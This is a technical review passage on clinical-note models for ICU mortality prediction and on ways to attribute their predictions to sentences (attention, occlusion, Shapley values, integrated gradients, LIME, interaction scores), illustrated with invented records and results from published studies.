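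*Improved patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes* (Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai, 2019) used an attention layer that could ease this problem. The layer includes a learned default vector in the weighted average for each note, so the model can rely on that vector when nothing in the note is relevant.

The best-known result from the 2016 convolutional model is an AUROC of 0.963 for death in hospital. It isn't comparable with the results of 48-hour models because the team, like Si and Roberts, left out discharge summaries but kept notes from a dying patient's last hours. A much simpler model based on word topics reached 0.930 on the same text. For death within 30 days of discharge, which no note from the stay could record, the topic model reached 0.800 and the convolutional model 0.858. The whole-stay notes evidently made hospital deaths easy to predict for any reasonable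 model.

### Adding a level for notes, and taking account of time

Si and Roberts added a third level, the note, between sentences and patients. A small version of BERT turns each sentence into a vector separately. A transformer then processes the sentences of a note together. In a transformer layer, each item's new vector includes a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the items, and the model learns how to set those weights. The average and the maximum of the new sentence vectors form the note vector, and another transformer does the same for the notes of a stay.

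Staff often write several notes within a short time, in an order that means little, so the model merges notes that fall within a set time span. This reduced 906,717 notes to 559,942 groups. In a separate task, predicting which patients had hypertension, the AUROC was 0.872 with merging and 0.856 without it. Merging makes explanations less precise, because one of the model's "notes" may contain both a nursing note and a radiology report. Anyone comparing note categories must therefore track which original note each sentence came from and can't rely on the model's note vectors.

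Their whole-stay results for death in hospital are still useful for comparing designs:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird (takes long text without a hierarchy) | 0.877 | 0.814 |
| Hierarchical attention network (LSTMs at every level) | 0.961 | 0.899 |
| BERT for words, LSTMs above | 0.961 | 0.895 |
| BERT for words, transformers above | 0.968 | 0.903 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a sequence in order and keeps a running memory of it. The AUROCs of the three hierarchical models are within 0.007 of one another, so using a hierarchy seems to have mattered far more than the choice of network at each level.

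The order and timing of notes can matter as much as their content. *Time Aware Transformer based Network for Clinical Notes Series Prediction* describes three patients whose notes have the same content but differ in order or in the gaps between them. The first patient survived and the other two died. A model that uses only content must give all three the same risk. A model that also uses order can pick out the second patient but cannot tell the first from the third. To account for timing as well, the paper's model learns how quickly a note's influence should fade.

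*CATAN*, Gero and Ho's chart-aware temporal attention network, represents each note as an attention-weighted combination of its words, then weights the notes with a second, time-aware attention layer. It has no sentence level, so its weights can rank words and notes but not sentences. The second layer takes recency into account, so the same text can score higher at hour 47 than at hour 3, and an explanation that omits the times will make this difference look arbitrary.

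### What happens when sentences mix

Feng and colleagues designed their model with explanation in mind. It processes a record in these steps:

1. BERT, with its parameters fixed, processes each sentence separately. The average of its last four layers gives a vector for each word.
2. Convolutional filters and a maximum turn the word vectors into a sentence vector sᵢ.
3. A two-layer transformer processes all the sentence vectors together and produces a new vector hᵢ for each sentence.
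4. A small network gives each hᵢ a number, and a softmax function turns those numbers into positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1.
5. The patient vector is p = Σ aᵢhᵢ, and a last layer turns it into a risk.

The transformer in the third step has several sets of attention weights in each layer, and the team thought it unclear how to derive an explanation from them. So they added the single explicit layer in the fourth step, whose weights determine which sentences the reader sees. The version with BERT pretrained on clinical notes reached an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.75 with ordinary BERT. They trained and tested on about equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so the predicted risks would be far too high in a real ICU without recalibration.

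The transformer makes clinical sense because one condition can change the meaning of another, and a model that combines sentences only in the final sum has limited ways to learn this. But after the third step, hᵢ depends on other sentences as well as sentence i.

The invented record shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the transformer leaves the first and third sentences unchanged but makes the second mostly a copy of the first:

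h₂ = 0.8 s₁ + 0.2 s₂

Suppose also that the explicit layer now gives weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The patient vector is

p = 0.1 s₁ + 0.6 × (0.8 s₁ + 0.2 s₂) + 0.3 s₃ = 0.58 s₁ + 0.12 s₂ + 0.30 s₃

The predicted risk is 29%, almost the same as before, and "Pupils fixed" still supplies more than half of the patient vector. But the highlighted sentence is now "Family at bedside". A reader might conclude that the model treats a family's visit as a sign of approaching death, and an auditor might report a problem that the model doesn't have. An auditor could just as easily miss a real problem, because a sentence about comfort measures could affect the prediction through a harmless-looking neighbouring sentence and never appear on the list.

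If the transformer mixes sentence j into position i with weight mᵢⱼ, the share of sentence j in the patient vector is Σᵢ aᵢmᵢⱼ, which may be very different from aⱼ. This formula is a simplification because real transformers have several layers with non-linear steps between them. Even without mixing, researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions.

The models differ in how much they mix information between sentences. Grnarova and colleagues' filters combine three neighbouring sentences, so a misplaced highlight would still be close to the right sentence. Si and Roberts's network mixes sentences within each merged group before it mixes the groups. In Feng and colleagues' model, any sentence within the 50,000-token limit can affect the vector of any other.

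### Sparse attention over words and over sentences

The softmax function never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every sentence in a long record gets some attention. *Mortality Prediction Models with Clinical Notes Using Sparse Attention* (Rios and Abu-Hanna, 2022) tested functions that can give zeros. One of them, sparsemax, subtracts the same amount from every raw score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For raw scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Another function, entmax, lies between the two.

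The study used notes from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-III stays, with up to 1,000 sentences per patient and 50 words per sentence. Of the patients, 13.2% died. Rios and Abu-Hanna tried each function in two designs. The local design applies attention only among the words within a sentence, then averages the results over the whole record. The hierarchical design uses transformers for words and then for sentences, so information from one sentence can affect how the model represents another. The figures are averages of five training runs. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), and lower is better.

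| Design | Attention function | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (words only) | Softmax | 0.824 | 0.435 | 0.085 |
| Local (words only) | Entmax | 0.827 | 0.445 | 0.084 |
| Local (words only) | Sparsemax | 0.834 | 0.467 | 0.087 |
| Hierarchical (words, then sentences) | Softmax | 0.839 | 0.462 | 0.093 |
| Hierarchical (words, then sentences) | Entmax | 0.828 | 0.433 | 0.114 |
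| Hierarchical (words, then sentences) | Sparsemax | 0.801 | 0.373 | 0.196 |

Sparse attention within sentences improved the ranking of patients. In example sentences with treatment-limitation orders, it also put most of its weight on the abbreviations for the orders. Sparse attention across sentences worsened the ranking and made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would produce a Brier score of about 0.115. The hierarchical entmax model did no better than that, and the sparsemax model did much worse, scoring 0.196. The paper describes the sparse hierarchical models as underpredicting risk, which is hard to reconcile with the sparsemax score. Predicting 0% for everyone would score only 0.132, so the sparsemax model must have given high risks to many patients who survived.

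In one example, sparsemax gave weight to only 8 of 174 sentences. Rios and Abu-Hanna attribute its poor results to dropping so many, since most stays have hundreds of sentences and the evidence is spread among them. It tended to drop sentences with treatment-limitation orders, which were among the most informative. This observation comes from a handful of examples that they call preliminary, but it is a reason not to judge an explanation by how short it is. A list of eight sentences can look like a clear account of the model's reasons even though the model discarded useful evidence to produce it.

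A sentence with zero weight can still affect the predicted risk, because a standard transformer layer also carries each sentence's own vector forward and this design averages all the sentence vectors at the end. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses orders that received zero weight should delete them and run the model again.

The local design deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It processes each sentence separately, then takes a plain average and applies a linear layer, so its log-odds are an exact sum of one term per sentence plus a constant. With sparsemax, its AUROC was only 0.005 below that of the best hierarchical model, about the size of the variation between training runs, and its AUPRC was slightly higher. On this benchmark, then, it ranked patients about as well as a model whose score can't be divided exactly among sentences.

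### Models that take in the whole record at once

A long-input model joins the notes into one document and lets every token affect every other, directly or over several layers. The first clinical versions, Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird, appeared in 2022 and accept 4,096 tokens. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) accepts 8,192. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) has the same limit and reports that Clinical ModernBERT was trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which may make that model worse at connecting distant parts of a document. Bakumenko and colleagues use Clinical ModernBERT for the notes component of their combined model and cut off anything beyond 8,192 tokens.

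These models predict well. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, fine-tuned several models for the 48-hour task on MIMIC-III. From text alone, ModernBERT, a general model with the 8,192-token limit, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Llama 3.1, a large language model trained to generate the outcome as its next token, reached 0.85, and the older BioClinicalBERT reached 0.83. Their training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as those of Rios and Abu-Hanna, whose best hierarchical model scored 0.839, about 0.03 below ModernBERT. The comparison favours ModernBERT because it had extensive pretraining, while the 2022 hierarchical model started from simple word vectors trained on the benchmark's own notes. The two studies may also have selected different notes.

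*Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units* (Malhotra, 2025) compared Llama 8B and Mistral 7B with much smaller models at predicting shock and concluded that the large models were not inherently better. The study had only 442 patients, 87 of them in the abnormal group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Its conclusion is nevertheless consistent with the ranking of ModernBERT and Llama in the mortality results.

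The evidence that a hierarchy improves mortality prediction is mixed. Kemp and colleagues (2019) predicted death from notes 24 hours after admission. Their hierarchical LSTM scored 0.825, slightly below the 0.832 of a model that ignored word order. The hierarchical model used only the latest 1,000 tokens, which may have lowered its score. The same approach clearly helped with diagnoses, where context determines whether "diabetes" refers to the patient or to a relative. Perhaps predicting death depends more on the overall tone and vocabulary of the notes than on any single phrase.

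Yang and colleagues published the most recent direct comparison in August 2026 and found small gains. A hierarchical transformer raised AUPRC over a flat model from 0.517 to 0.530 on MIMIC-III and from 0.425 to 0.438 on MIMIC-IV. Si and Roberts found a far larger gap between their network and BigBird, perhaps partly because they used more text, with notes from the whole stay. Of the time-aware models that Yang and colleagues used as baselines, the best on MIMIC-III scored 0.561 there but 0.417 on MIMIC-IV, below the flat model, so the best design for one database may not be the best for another.

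Their own system still has two levels. It encodes at most the latest five notes separately, with up to 1,024 tokens each, and then combines them by time. Hierarchies are also still used outside the ICU. *An Order-Sensitive Hierarchical Neural Model for Early Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) applies one to the notes of Dutch family doctors. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* (2025) weights recognised medical terms within each sentence and then combines the sentences, but it discards any sentence without such a term. An ICU model built that way might discard "family wishes to stop", and no explanation could then include it.

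Sentence attribution is still a reason to build a sentence hierarchy in 2026, provided that the sentences stay separate until the last step. A long-input model has no sentence vectors, and each of its token vectors may carry content from anywhere in the record. If the notes fit within 8,192 tokens, there is little reason to build a hierarchy for accuracy alone.

Encoding sentences separately also means that testing them takes less computation. Si and Roberts report an average of 174 sentences per record and 19 tokens per sentence. To test each sentence in such a record by removing it, a long-input model must process about 570,000 tokens in total. A hierarchical model whose lower level handles each sentence alone can process the 3,306 tokens once, store the sentence vectors and rerun only the small upper layers. The difference hardly matters for one patient, but it becomes important in an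 audit, which may cover thousands.

A sensible starting point is therefore a modern pretrained model applied to one sentence at a time, with a plain average or a single attention layer to combine the outputs. The builder should also train a long-input model on the same patients. If the two have similar AUROC, AUPRC and calibration, the sentence-level model is the better choice for an audit. If the long-input model is clearly better, combinations of sentences probably carry information that separate sentence scores can't fully express, and anyone presenting the explanation should say so.

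| Design choice | Example | Consequence for explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average separate sentence vectors, then apply a linear layer | Local design of Rios and Abu-Hanna | The log-odds divide exactly among sentences; the model has little ability to learn from combinations of sentences |
| Weight separate sentence vectors with one attention layer | The invented record | Report aᵢ(w · sᵢ), since the weight alone has no direction; removing a sentence changes the other weights |
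| Combine neighbouring sentences and keep the largest values | Grnarova and colleagues | Credit belongs to windows of three sentences; many sentences have no effect |
| Make each sentence predict the outcome | Grnarova and colleagues | Every sentence gets its own risk, which is not its contribution; neutral sentences can rank too high |
| Add a vector for the note category | Grnarova and colleagues | The score reflects words and category together; keep the category fixed in tests |
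| Merge notes written close together | Si and Roberts | A note-level score may cover several categories; store the source of each sentence |
| Weight notes by time | Gero and Ho | The same words can score differently at different hours; show the time |
| Mix sentences with a transformer before the attention layer | Feng and colleagues | The highlighted sentence may carry another sentence's content; check by removing sentences from the input |
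| Use sparse attention across sentences | Hierarchical design of Rios and Abu-Hanna | The list is short but may omit important evidence; a zero weight does not prove zero influence |
| Limit the length or discard sentences | Kemp and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Text outside the limit has no score; mark it as unread, not as unimportant |
| Process the whole record at once | Ravichandran and colleagues | No sentence vectors exist; sentence scores must come from changing the input or from gradients, at a higher cost |

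## Calculating how much each sentence contributed

When a model averages separate sentence vectors and then applies a linear layer, its log-odds can be divided exactly among the sentences. Any other model requires a choice of attribution method, and two correct methods can give the same sentence very different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They say much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities.

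An invented record of five sentences shows what each method measures. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.

| Sentence | Category | Text | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nursing | "On two vasopressors" | +1.2 |
| B | Physician | "Comfort measures only" | +2.0 if C is absent, nothing more if C is present |
| C | Nursing | "Comfort measures only", copied from B | +2.0 if B is absent, nothing more if B is present |
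| D | Radiology | "No pneumothorax" | −0.3 |
| E | Nursing | "Skin intact" | 0 |

With no sentences, the model's log-odds are −2.2, a risk of 0.10. With all five, they are −2.2 + 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, a risk of 0.668. Together the sentences raise the log-odds by 2.9, and most of the methods below divide that 2.9 among them.

In the formulas, F(S) is the model's log-odds when the record contains only the sentences in the set S. N is the full record, n is its number of sentences, and ∅ is a record with no sentences.

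### Attention weights

An attention layer gives each sentence a raw score u and turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores are 1.6 for A, B and C, 1.4 for D, and 0 for E. The weights are then 0.25 for A, B and C, 0.20 for D, and 0.05 for E. They require no extra computation, because the model has already calculated them to make its prediction.

As with "No effusion" in the earlier record, the attention weights don't show whether a sentence raises or lowers the risk. D gets a fifth of the attention although it lowers the risk, and E gets a twentieth although it has no effect on it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyzes a small attention model mathematically and shows that the weights also leave out the last layer, which may cancel a heavily weighted item's contribution.

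*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low attention marks evidence against a prediction, using sets of digit images in which a known rule determines which images support the label and which contradict it. A standard attention model scored 86.8 out of 100 (AUPRC) at picking out the supporting images. Its average fell to 53.1 when the test also counted contradicting images, with low attention taken as the sign of contradiction. A model that gives every image a signed score reached 76.8 on the same test.

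The usual fix is to multiply a sentence's attention weight by the prediction its vector would produce, as in the term aᵢ(w · sᵢ) from the earlier example. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) replaces aᵢ with exp(uᵢ), because the attention weights must add up to 1 and the same sentence would therefore score lower in a patient with more notes.

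The argument over attention goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. In *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019) used attention to explain predictions of death after discharge from the ICU. They replied that the model used these weights even if others were possible. That is fair, but it only justifies treating attention as a description of one step in the calculation. For the patients at highest risk, their model attended mostly to text about end-of-life care, which probably raised the predicted risk, but the weights alone can't show that it did.

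### A sentence alone, and a record without it

Another simple approach is to run the trained model on one sentence at a time:

score alone = F({s}) − F(∅)

This takes n + 1 runs. In the invented record it gives A 1.2, B 2.0, C 2.0, D −0.3 and E 0, which correspond to risks of 0.27, 0.45, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.10. The scores add up to 4.9, which is too much by exactly 2.0 because they count the comfort-measures statement twice. (The sentence predictions of Grnarova and colleagues are a different quantity, since a separately trained output produces them.)

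Occlusion starts from the full record and deletes one sentence at a time, so the score for sentence s is F(N) − F(N without s). It also takes n + 1 runs. A now scores 1.2, D scores −0.3, and B, C and E score 0. Deleting either B or C alone changes nothing because the other is still there, but deleting both cuts the risk from 0.668 to 0.214. An auditor who ranked sentences by occlusion would conclude that comfort-care decisions don't affect the estimate, when they affect it more than any other statement in the record.

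Leaving out one contributor at a time can also undervalue overlapping work outside medicine. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among AI agents that work as a team. In one case with overlapping work, averaging over many possible teams credited two of the roles with 3.0 and 11.0, while leaving out one agent at a time credited them with 0.0 and 8.0. The problem is especially serious in clinical notes because staff copy so much of the text.

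The easiest remedy is to remove all copies of a statement together. For B and C, this gives 0.7 − (−1.3) = 2.0. This method requires the list of copies that the builder should have stored when preparing the notes, and it will miss a paraphrase such as "no further escalation" unless someone has added it to the list.

### Shapley values

Imagine adding the five sentences to an empty record one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the log-odds change at each step. A sentence's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula,

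φₛ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with s) − F(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain s, and |S| is the number of sentences in S. The factorials count how often exactly those sentences come before s.

Five sentences can be added in 120 orders. In 60 of them B comes before C, so B adds 2.0 and C adds 0. In the other 60 the amounts are reversed, so B and C each average 1.0. A adds 1.2 in every order, D adds −0.3 and E adds 0. The five averages sum to 2.9. They always sum to the full change, because every order starts at the empty record and ends at the complete one.

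Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division with four properties. The scores add up to the total. Interchangeable contributors get equal scores. A contributor that never changes anything gets zero. If the quantity to be divided is the sum of two others, each contributor's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

An exact calculation for a record with n sentences needs 2ⁿ model runs. That is 32 runs for this record and about 2 × 10⁵² for one with 174 sentences, the average in Si and Roberts's data. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Two approximations are common for longer records.

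- **Sampled orders.** Draw M random orders and average. In each order B scores either 2.0 or 0, so the standard error of its average is 1/√M, or 0.32 after 10 orders and 0.10 after 100. For 174 sentences, 100 orders take about 17,400 runs. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces the output of language models back to passages in long inputs, describes the same dilemma: few orders give poor results and many cost too much.
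- **KernelSHAP.** Draw random sets of sentences, run the model on each, and fit a linear regression with one coefficient per sentence. A set of k sentences gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n,k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n,k) is the number of sets of that size, and the fit must match the model exactly on the empty and full records. If the regression uses every possible set, its coefficients are the Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses 2ⁿ or 10n runs, whichever is smaller, as a rule of thumb. That is 1,740 runs for 174 sentences.

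Averaging a sentence's score alone and its occlusion score takes even fewer runs, about 2n. For B this gives (2.0 + 0)/2 = 1.0. The average equals the Shapley value when sentences affect one another only in pairs. It fails with three copies, giving each 1.0 instead of the Shapley value of 0.67. The scores then add up to more than the total, so the error is easy to notice.

The equal split between B and C is a convention that can mislead. Shapley values rank A first, at 1.2, although the comfort-measures statement contributes 2.0 in total, because B and C get only 1.0 each. With four copies, each would get 0.5, so the more often staff copy a statement, the lower it ranks.

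Treating all the copies as one contributor solves this. A then gets 1.2, B and C together get 2.0, D gets −0.3 and E gets 0, and the display can show that the statement appears in two places. How credit is split between B and C also affects totals by note category, because one sentence is a physician's and the other a nurse's.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. Integrated gradients add up these rates along a straight path from a comparison input x′, such as a record whose word vectors are all zeros, to the real input x:

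IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is a single entry of a single word's vector, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. To get sentence scores:

1. Choose the comparison input and a number of steps between it and the real record.
2. At each step, run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient for every entry.
3. Average the gradients over the steps and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
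4. Add up the results over the entries of each word, then over the words of each sentence, keeping the signs.
5. Check that the sentence scores, plus any for tokens that belong to no sentence, add up to F(x) − F(x′), as they should in theory.

B and C show why the gradient is averaged along the path. Let b and c run from 0 (sentence absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the model's response to the pair is 2.0 × (b + c − bc), which equals 2.0 whenever either sentence is fully present. The gradient for b is 2.0 × (1 − c). In the real record c is 1, so this gradient is zero, and the same holds for c. A plain gradient therefore gives both copies zero, as occlusion does. Along the path, b and c both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1, and the average of 2.0 × (1 − α) is 1.0. Each copy gets 1.0, the same as its Shapley value.

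That match depends on the invented formula. A real network could treat complete sentences the same way the formula does but respond differently to half-present ones, and so divide the credit unevenly. No note contains half a word, so training doesn't teach the model how to respond to the inputs along most of the path.

The most useful recent tests on text come from Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their model scores how goal-directed a text is. Of the four comparison inputs they tried, zeros worked best overall, and mask tokens (the placeholders that language models learn to fill in) were worst at identifying the words the model depended on. The gap in step 5 barely shrank after about 300 steps. Bakumenko and colleagues used 20 steps for their vital signs, which may be enough for that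 model, but the only way to know is to report the gap. The texts in the 2025 tests had at most 64 tokens, so a record of several thousand tokens needs its own check.

For display, Aghababaei's team also zeroed every score whose sign disagreed with the overall prediction and hid scores below the average. In a mortality display, the zeroing would remove D and all other evidence for survival from the explanation for any high-risk patient.

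The calculation takes 300 forward and backward passes whether a record has five sentences or 500, although each pass takes longer on a longer record.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one record. Lopardo and colleagues describe the version for words. Applied to sentences, it works like this:

1. Make many altered records by removing random sets of sentences, and run the model on each.
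2. Give each altered record a weight π, larger when fewer sentences are missing.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which sentences are present.

The regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₖ πₖ ( F(Sₖ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢzₖᵢ )² + λ Σᵢ βᵢ²

where zₖᵢ is 1 if altered record k contains sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The λ term keeps the coefficients small. Each βᵢ is a sentence's score.

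The scores depend on how many sentences the altered records keep. In a simplified version with a very large sample, equal weights and no λ term, where each sentence stays with probability q, the coefficients for B and C are 2.0 × (1 − q). Each copy scores 1.0 when q is 0.5, but only 0.2 when q is 0.9, because the other copy is nearly always there. Neither value of q is the correct one, so a LIME score is hard to interpret without its sampling settings. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression but fixes the weights, which removes this choice, so there is little reason to prefer LIME for sentences.

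| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Sentence alone | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Occlusion | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| LIME, half the sentences kept | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 2.9 |
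| LIME, nine in ten kept | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

All the signed methods agree on A, D and E, whose effects don't depend on any other sentence. They differ only on the copies.

### Deleting, blanking or replacing a sentence

So far "absent" has meant deleted. There are at least three ways to take a sentence out, and they can produce different scores.

Deleting a sentence produces a record that could exist, since staff might never have written that sentence. But deletion also moves later text forward, which matters if the model cuts off long inputs. Bakumenko's notes model, for example, cuts off its input at 8,192 tokens, so deleting 20 tokens from a longer record lets in 20 new ones. The score then combines the effect of removing the sentence with the effect of adding new text. Truncating the record before deleting the sentence avoids this.

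Blanking replaces every word in a sentence with a mask token or a vector of zeros. This keeps the positions of the other sentences fixed, but the training data may not have included a run of 20 blanks, and the model's response to them may have little to do with the missing content.

Replacement substitutes another sentence for the original, and the choice of substitute changes the comparison. Deleting B and C lowers the log-odds by 2.0, from 0.7 to −1.3, which is the effect of a comfort-care decision compared with no mention of the subject. Suppose "full code" lowers the log-odds by 0.4. Replacing B and C with it then takes the log-odds from 0.7 to −1.7, and the difference grows to 2.4 because the comparison is now with a decision to continue full treatment.

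The choice is harder when sentences usually occur together. Deletion creates many unusual records, such as one that mentions a morphine infusion and a chaplain's visit but no comfort-care decision. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute about how to handle this. One side prefers to remove an input and leave the others alone, even if the result is unrealistic, while the other averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the remaining features. The realistic average can give "chaplain visited" credit because it usually accompanies a comfort-care decision, even if the sentence has no effect on the model's output. For a model audit, where the aim is to learn which text the model uses, simple removal is better.

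Bakumenko and colleagues excluded patients who had no notes in the first 48 hours, so their notes model was never trained on an empty record and its output for one is unreliable. Shapley values, integrated gradients with a blank comparison and scoring a sentence alone all start from that output, but occlusion doesn't use it. If a model gives an empty record a risk as high as 0.60, the average output over a sample of other patients' notes is a more sensible starting point.

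### Log-odds or probability

Every score above is in log-odds. On that scale, sentence A has the same effect whichever other sentences are present, but its effect on the probability varies. Adding A to the empty record raises the risk by 0.169, from 0.100 to 0.269, while adding it last raises the risk by 0.291, from 0.378 to 0.668. The Shapley values on the probability scale are 0.245 for A, 0.189 each for B and C, −0.055 for D and 0 for E, which sum to the total rise of 0.568.

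The probability scale also makes patients hard to compare, because the same change in log-odds moves the predicted risk much less when that risk is already close to 100%.

Log-odds are therefore the better scale for calculating scores and for comparing them between patients. Clinicians rarely think in log-odds, so a display can translate the important results into probabilities, such as "without the two comfort-measures sentences, the estimate would be 21% instead of 67%". This is easier to understand than a score of 2.0, and it doesn't imply that probabilities can be added.

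### When two sentences must be read together

Using whole sentences as the unit solves one problem that word scores have. In a phrase such as "not lazy", Aghababaei and colleagues found that "not" received most of the score, so they added up the scores of related words. "No pneumothorax" gets a single score for the same reason. But a sentence can also change the meaning of another sentence. Consider a second invented record:

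- P, at 10:00: "Plan: comfort measures only."
- Q, at 14:00: "Above plan cancelled, continue full treatment."

Suppose the model handles this perfectly. P alone adds 2.0 to the log-odds, Q alone adds nothing, and together they add nothing.

| Method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 2.0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −2.0 |
| Shapley value | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Every row is calculated correctly, but none shows that Q cancels P. The Shapley values are perhaps the most misleading, because an auditor who saw "comfort measures only" at +1.0 might report that the model relies on a plan that no longer applies, even though its prediction correctly accounts for the cancellation.

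An interaction score measures what two sentences do together beyond what each does separately:

I(P,Q) = F({P,Q}) − F({P}) − F({Q}) + F(∅)

Here the pair's contribution is −2.2 + 0.2 + 2.2 − 2.2 = −2.0. P alone contributes +2.0 and Q alone contributes 0, so the pair's contribution cancels P's and the total is zero.

B and C also have an interaction of −2.0, but here the cause is repetition rather than cancellation. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to see each sentence's separate effect as well as the interaction. The separate effects are 2.0 and 2.0 for the repeated sentences, and 2.0 and 0 for the cancelled plan.

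In a longer record, the interaction between two sentences can depend on which other sentences are present. The Shapley–Taylor index averages the interaction over random orders, much as a Shapley value averages single effects. Integrated Hessians measure it using second derivatives along a path, and need about K² passes where ordinary integrated gradients need K. A simpler option is to compare four versions of the full record: complete, without the first sentence, without the second, and without both. Occlusion already provides the first three, so each pair needs only one new run, but 174 sentences form 15,051 pairs. It therefore makes sense to test a short list, such as suspected copies, orders and their reversals, and sentences that refer to "above" or "previous" findings.

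Interactions can also involve phrases within the sentences. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes a method that scores pairs of words, links the words into a network and groups closely connected ones to produce a pair of phrases. For P and Q, it might return "comfort measures only" and "plan cancelled", which a reader could understand at once. Sun's examples pair a claim with its evidence for fact-checking, and these texts are far shorter than ICU records.

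A model that adds up separate sentence scores would avoid interactions, but it could not learn that Q cancels P. On a task where an image counts only if a certain other image is present, Chraki and colleagues found that an additive model reached an AUROC of 0.810, while a transformer that mixes information between images reached 0.946. On the mortality benchmark of Rios and Abu-Hanna, a model that kept sentences separate did almost as well as the best one that mixed them. Cancelled plans and similar cases may be too rare there to affect average performance, though they would still matter for the patients concerned.

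### Cheaper methods for long records

Most of these calculations are practical for a model that encodes each sentence separately. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation for models that process the whole record at once.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. It distributes the model's output backwards through each layer to the words. In *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) adapted it to a transformer that predicts ICU deaths, partly because they considered LIME and Shapley methods too computationally demanding for complex networks. The rules for distributing the output have to suit the architecture, which is why Bakumenko's team chose integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey add that some rules can give credit to an input that has no effect, so E might not score zero.

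The newest proposal, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), approximates occlusion. It gives each token an adjustable setting that ranges from fully present to fully removed. One backward pass gives the exact first-order effect of every setting. The method then changes all the settings at once by random amounts, many times, and uses the resulting derivatives to estimate the nonlinear part of each token's effect. It directly measures the effects of the few tokens whose estimates are likely to have the largest errors. The same approach works for groups of tokens, such as sentences.

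The number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the text. Liaw's team also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. If the unstated constant were 1, an error of 0.05 would take about 35 evaluations and an error of 0.01 about 215. Ordinary occlusion needs only about 174 runs for a record of 174 sentences, so the method would save nothing at the smaller error, and each of its evaluations takes more computation than a normal run. The saving becomes large when there are thousands of pieces to score. The guarantee also assumes that the model responds smoothly to the dials. The team's experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a retrieval task. Since the method estimates occlusion scores, it would still give B and C zero.

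Liaw and colleagues list other shortcuts, including hierarchical attribution and proxy models. A hierarchical search might remove whole notes first, then test single sentences only in the notes that mattered. This search fails on copied text. If B is the only sentence in the physician's note, removing that note changes nothing, so the search never tests B. A proxy is a smaller model used in place of the real one. Its scores describe the proxy, so auditors who use them should repeat the most important removals on the real model.

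### Which method to use

| What the user wants to know | Method | Cost for 174 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Would the estimate change if this sentence were missing? | Occlusion | 175 runs |
| Does the model use this statement, wherever it appears? | Occlusion of all copies together | One run per statement, plus the full record |
| What would the model predict from this sentence alone? | Sentence alone | 175 runs |
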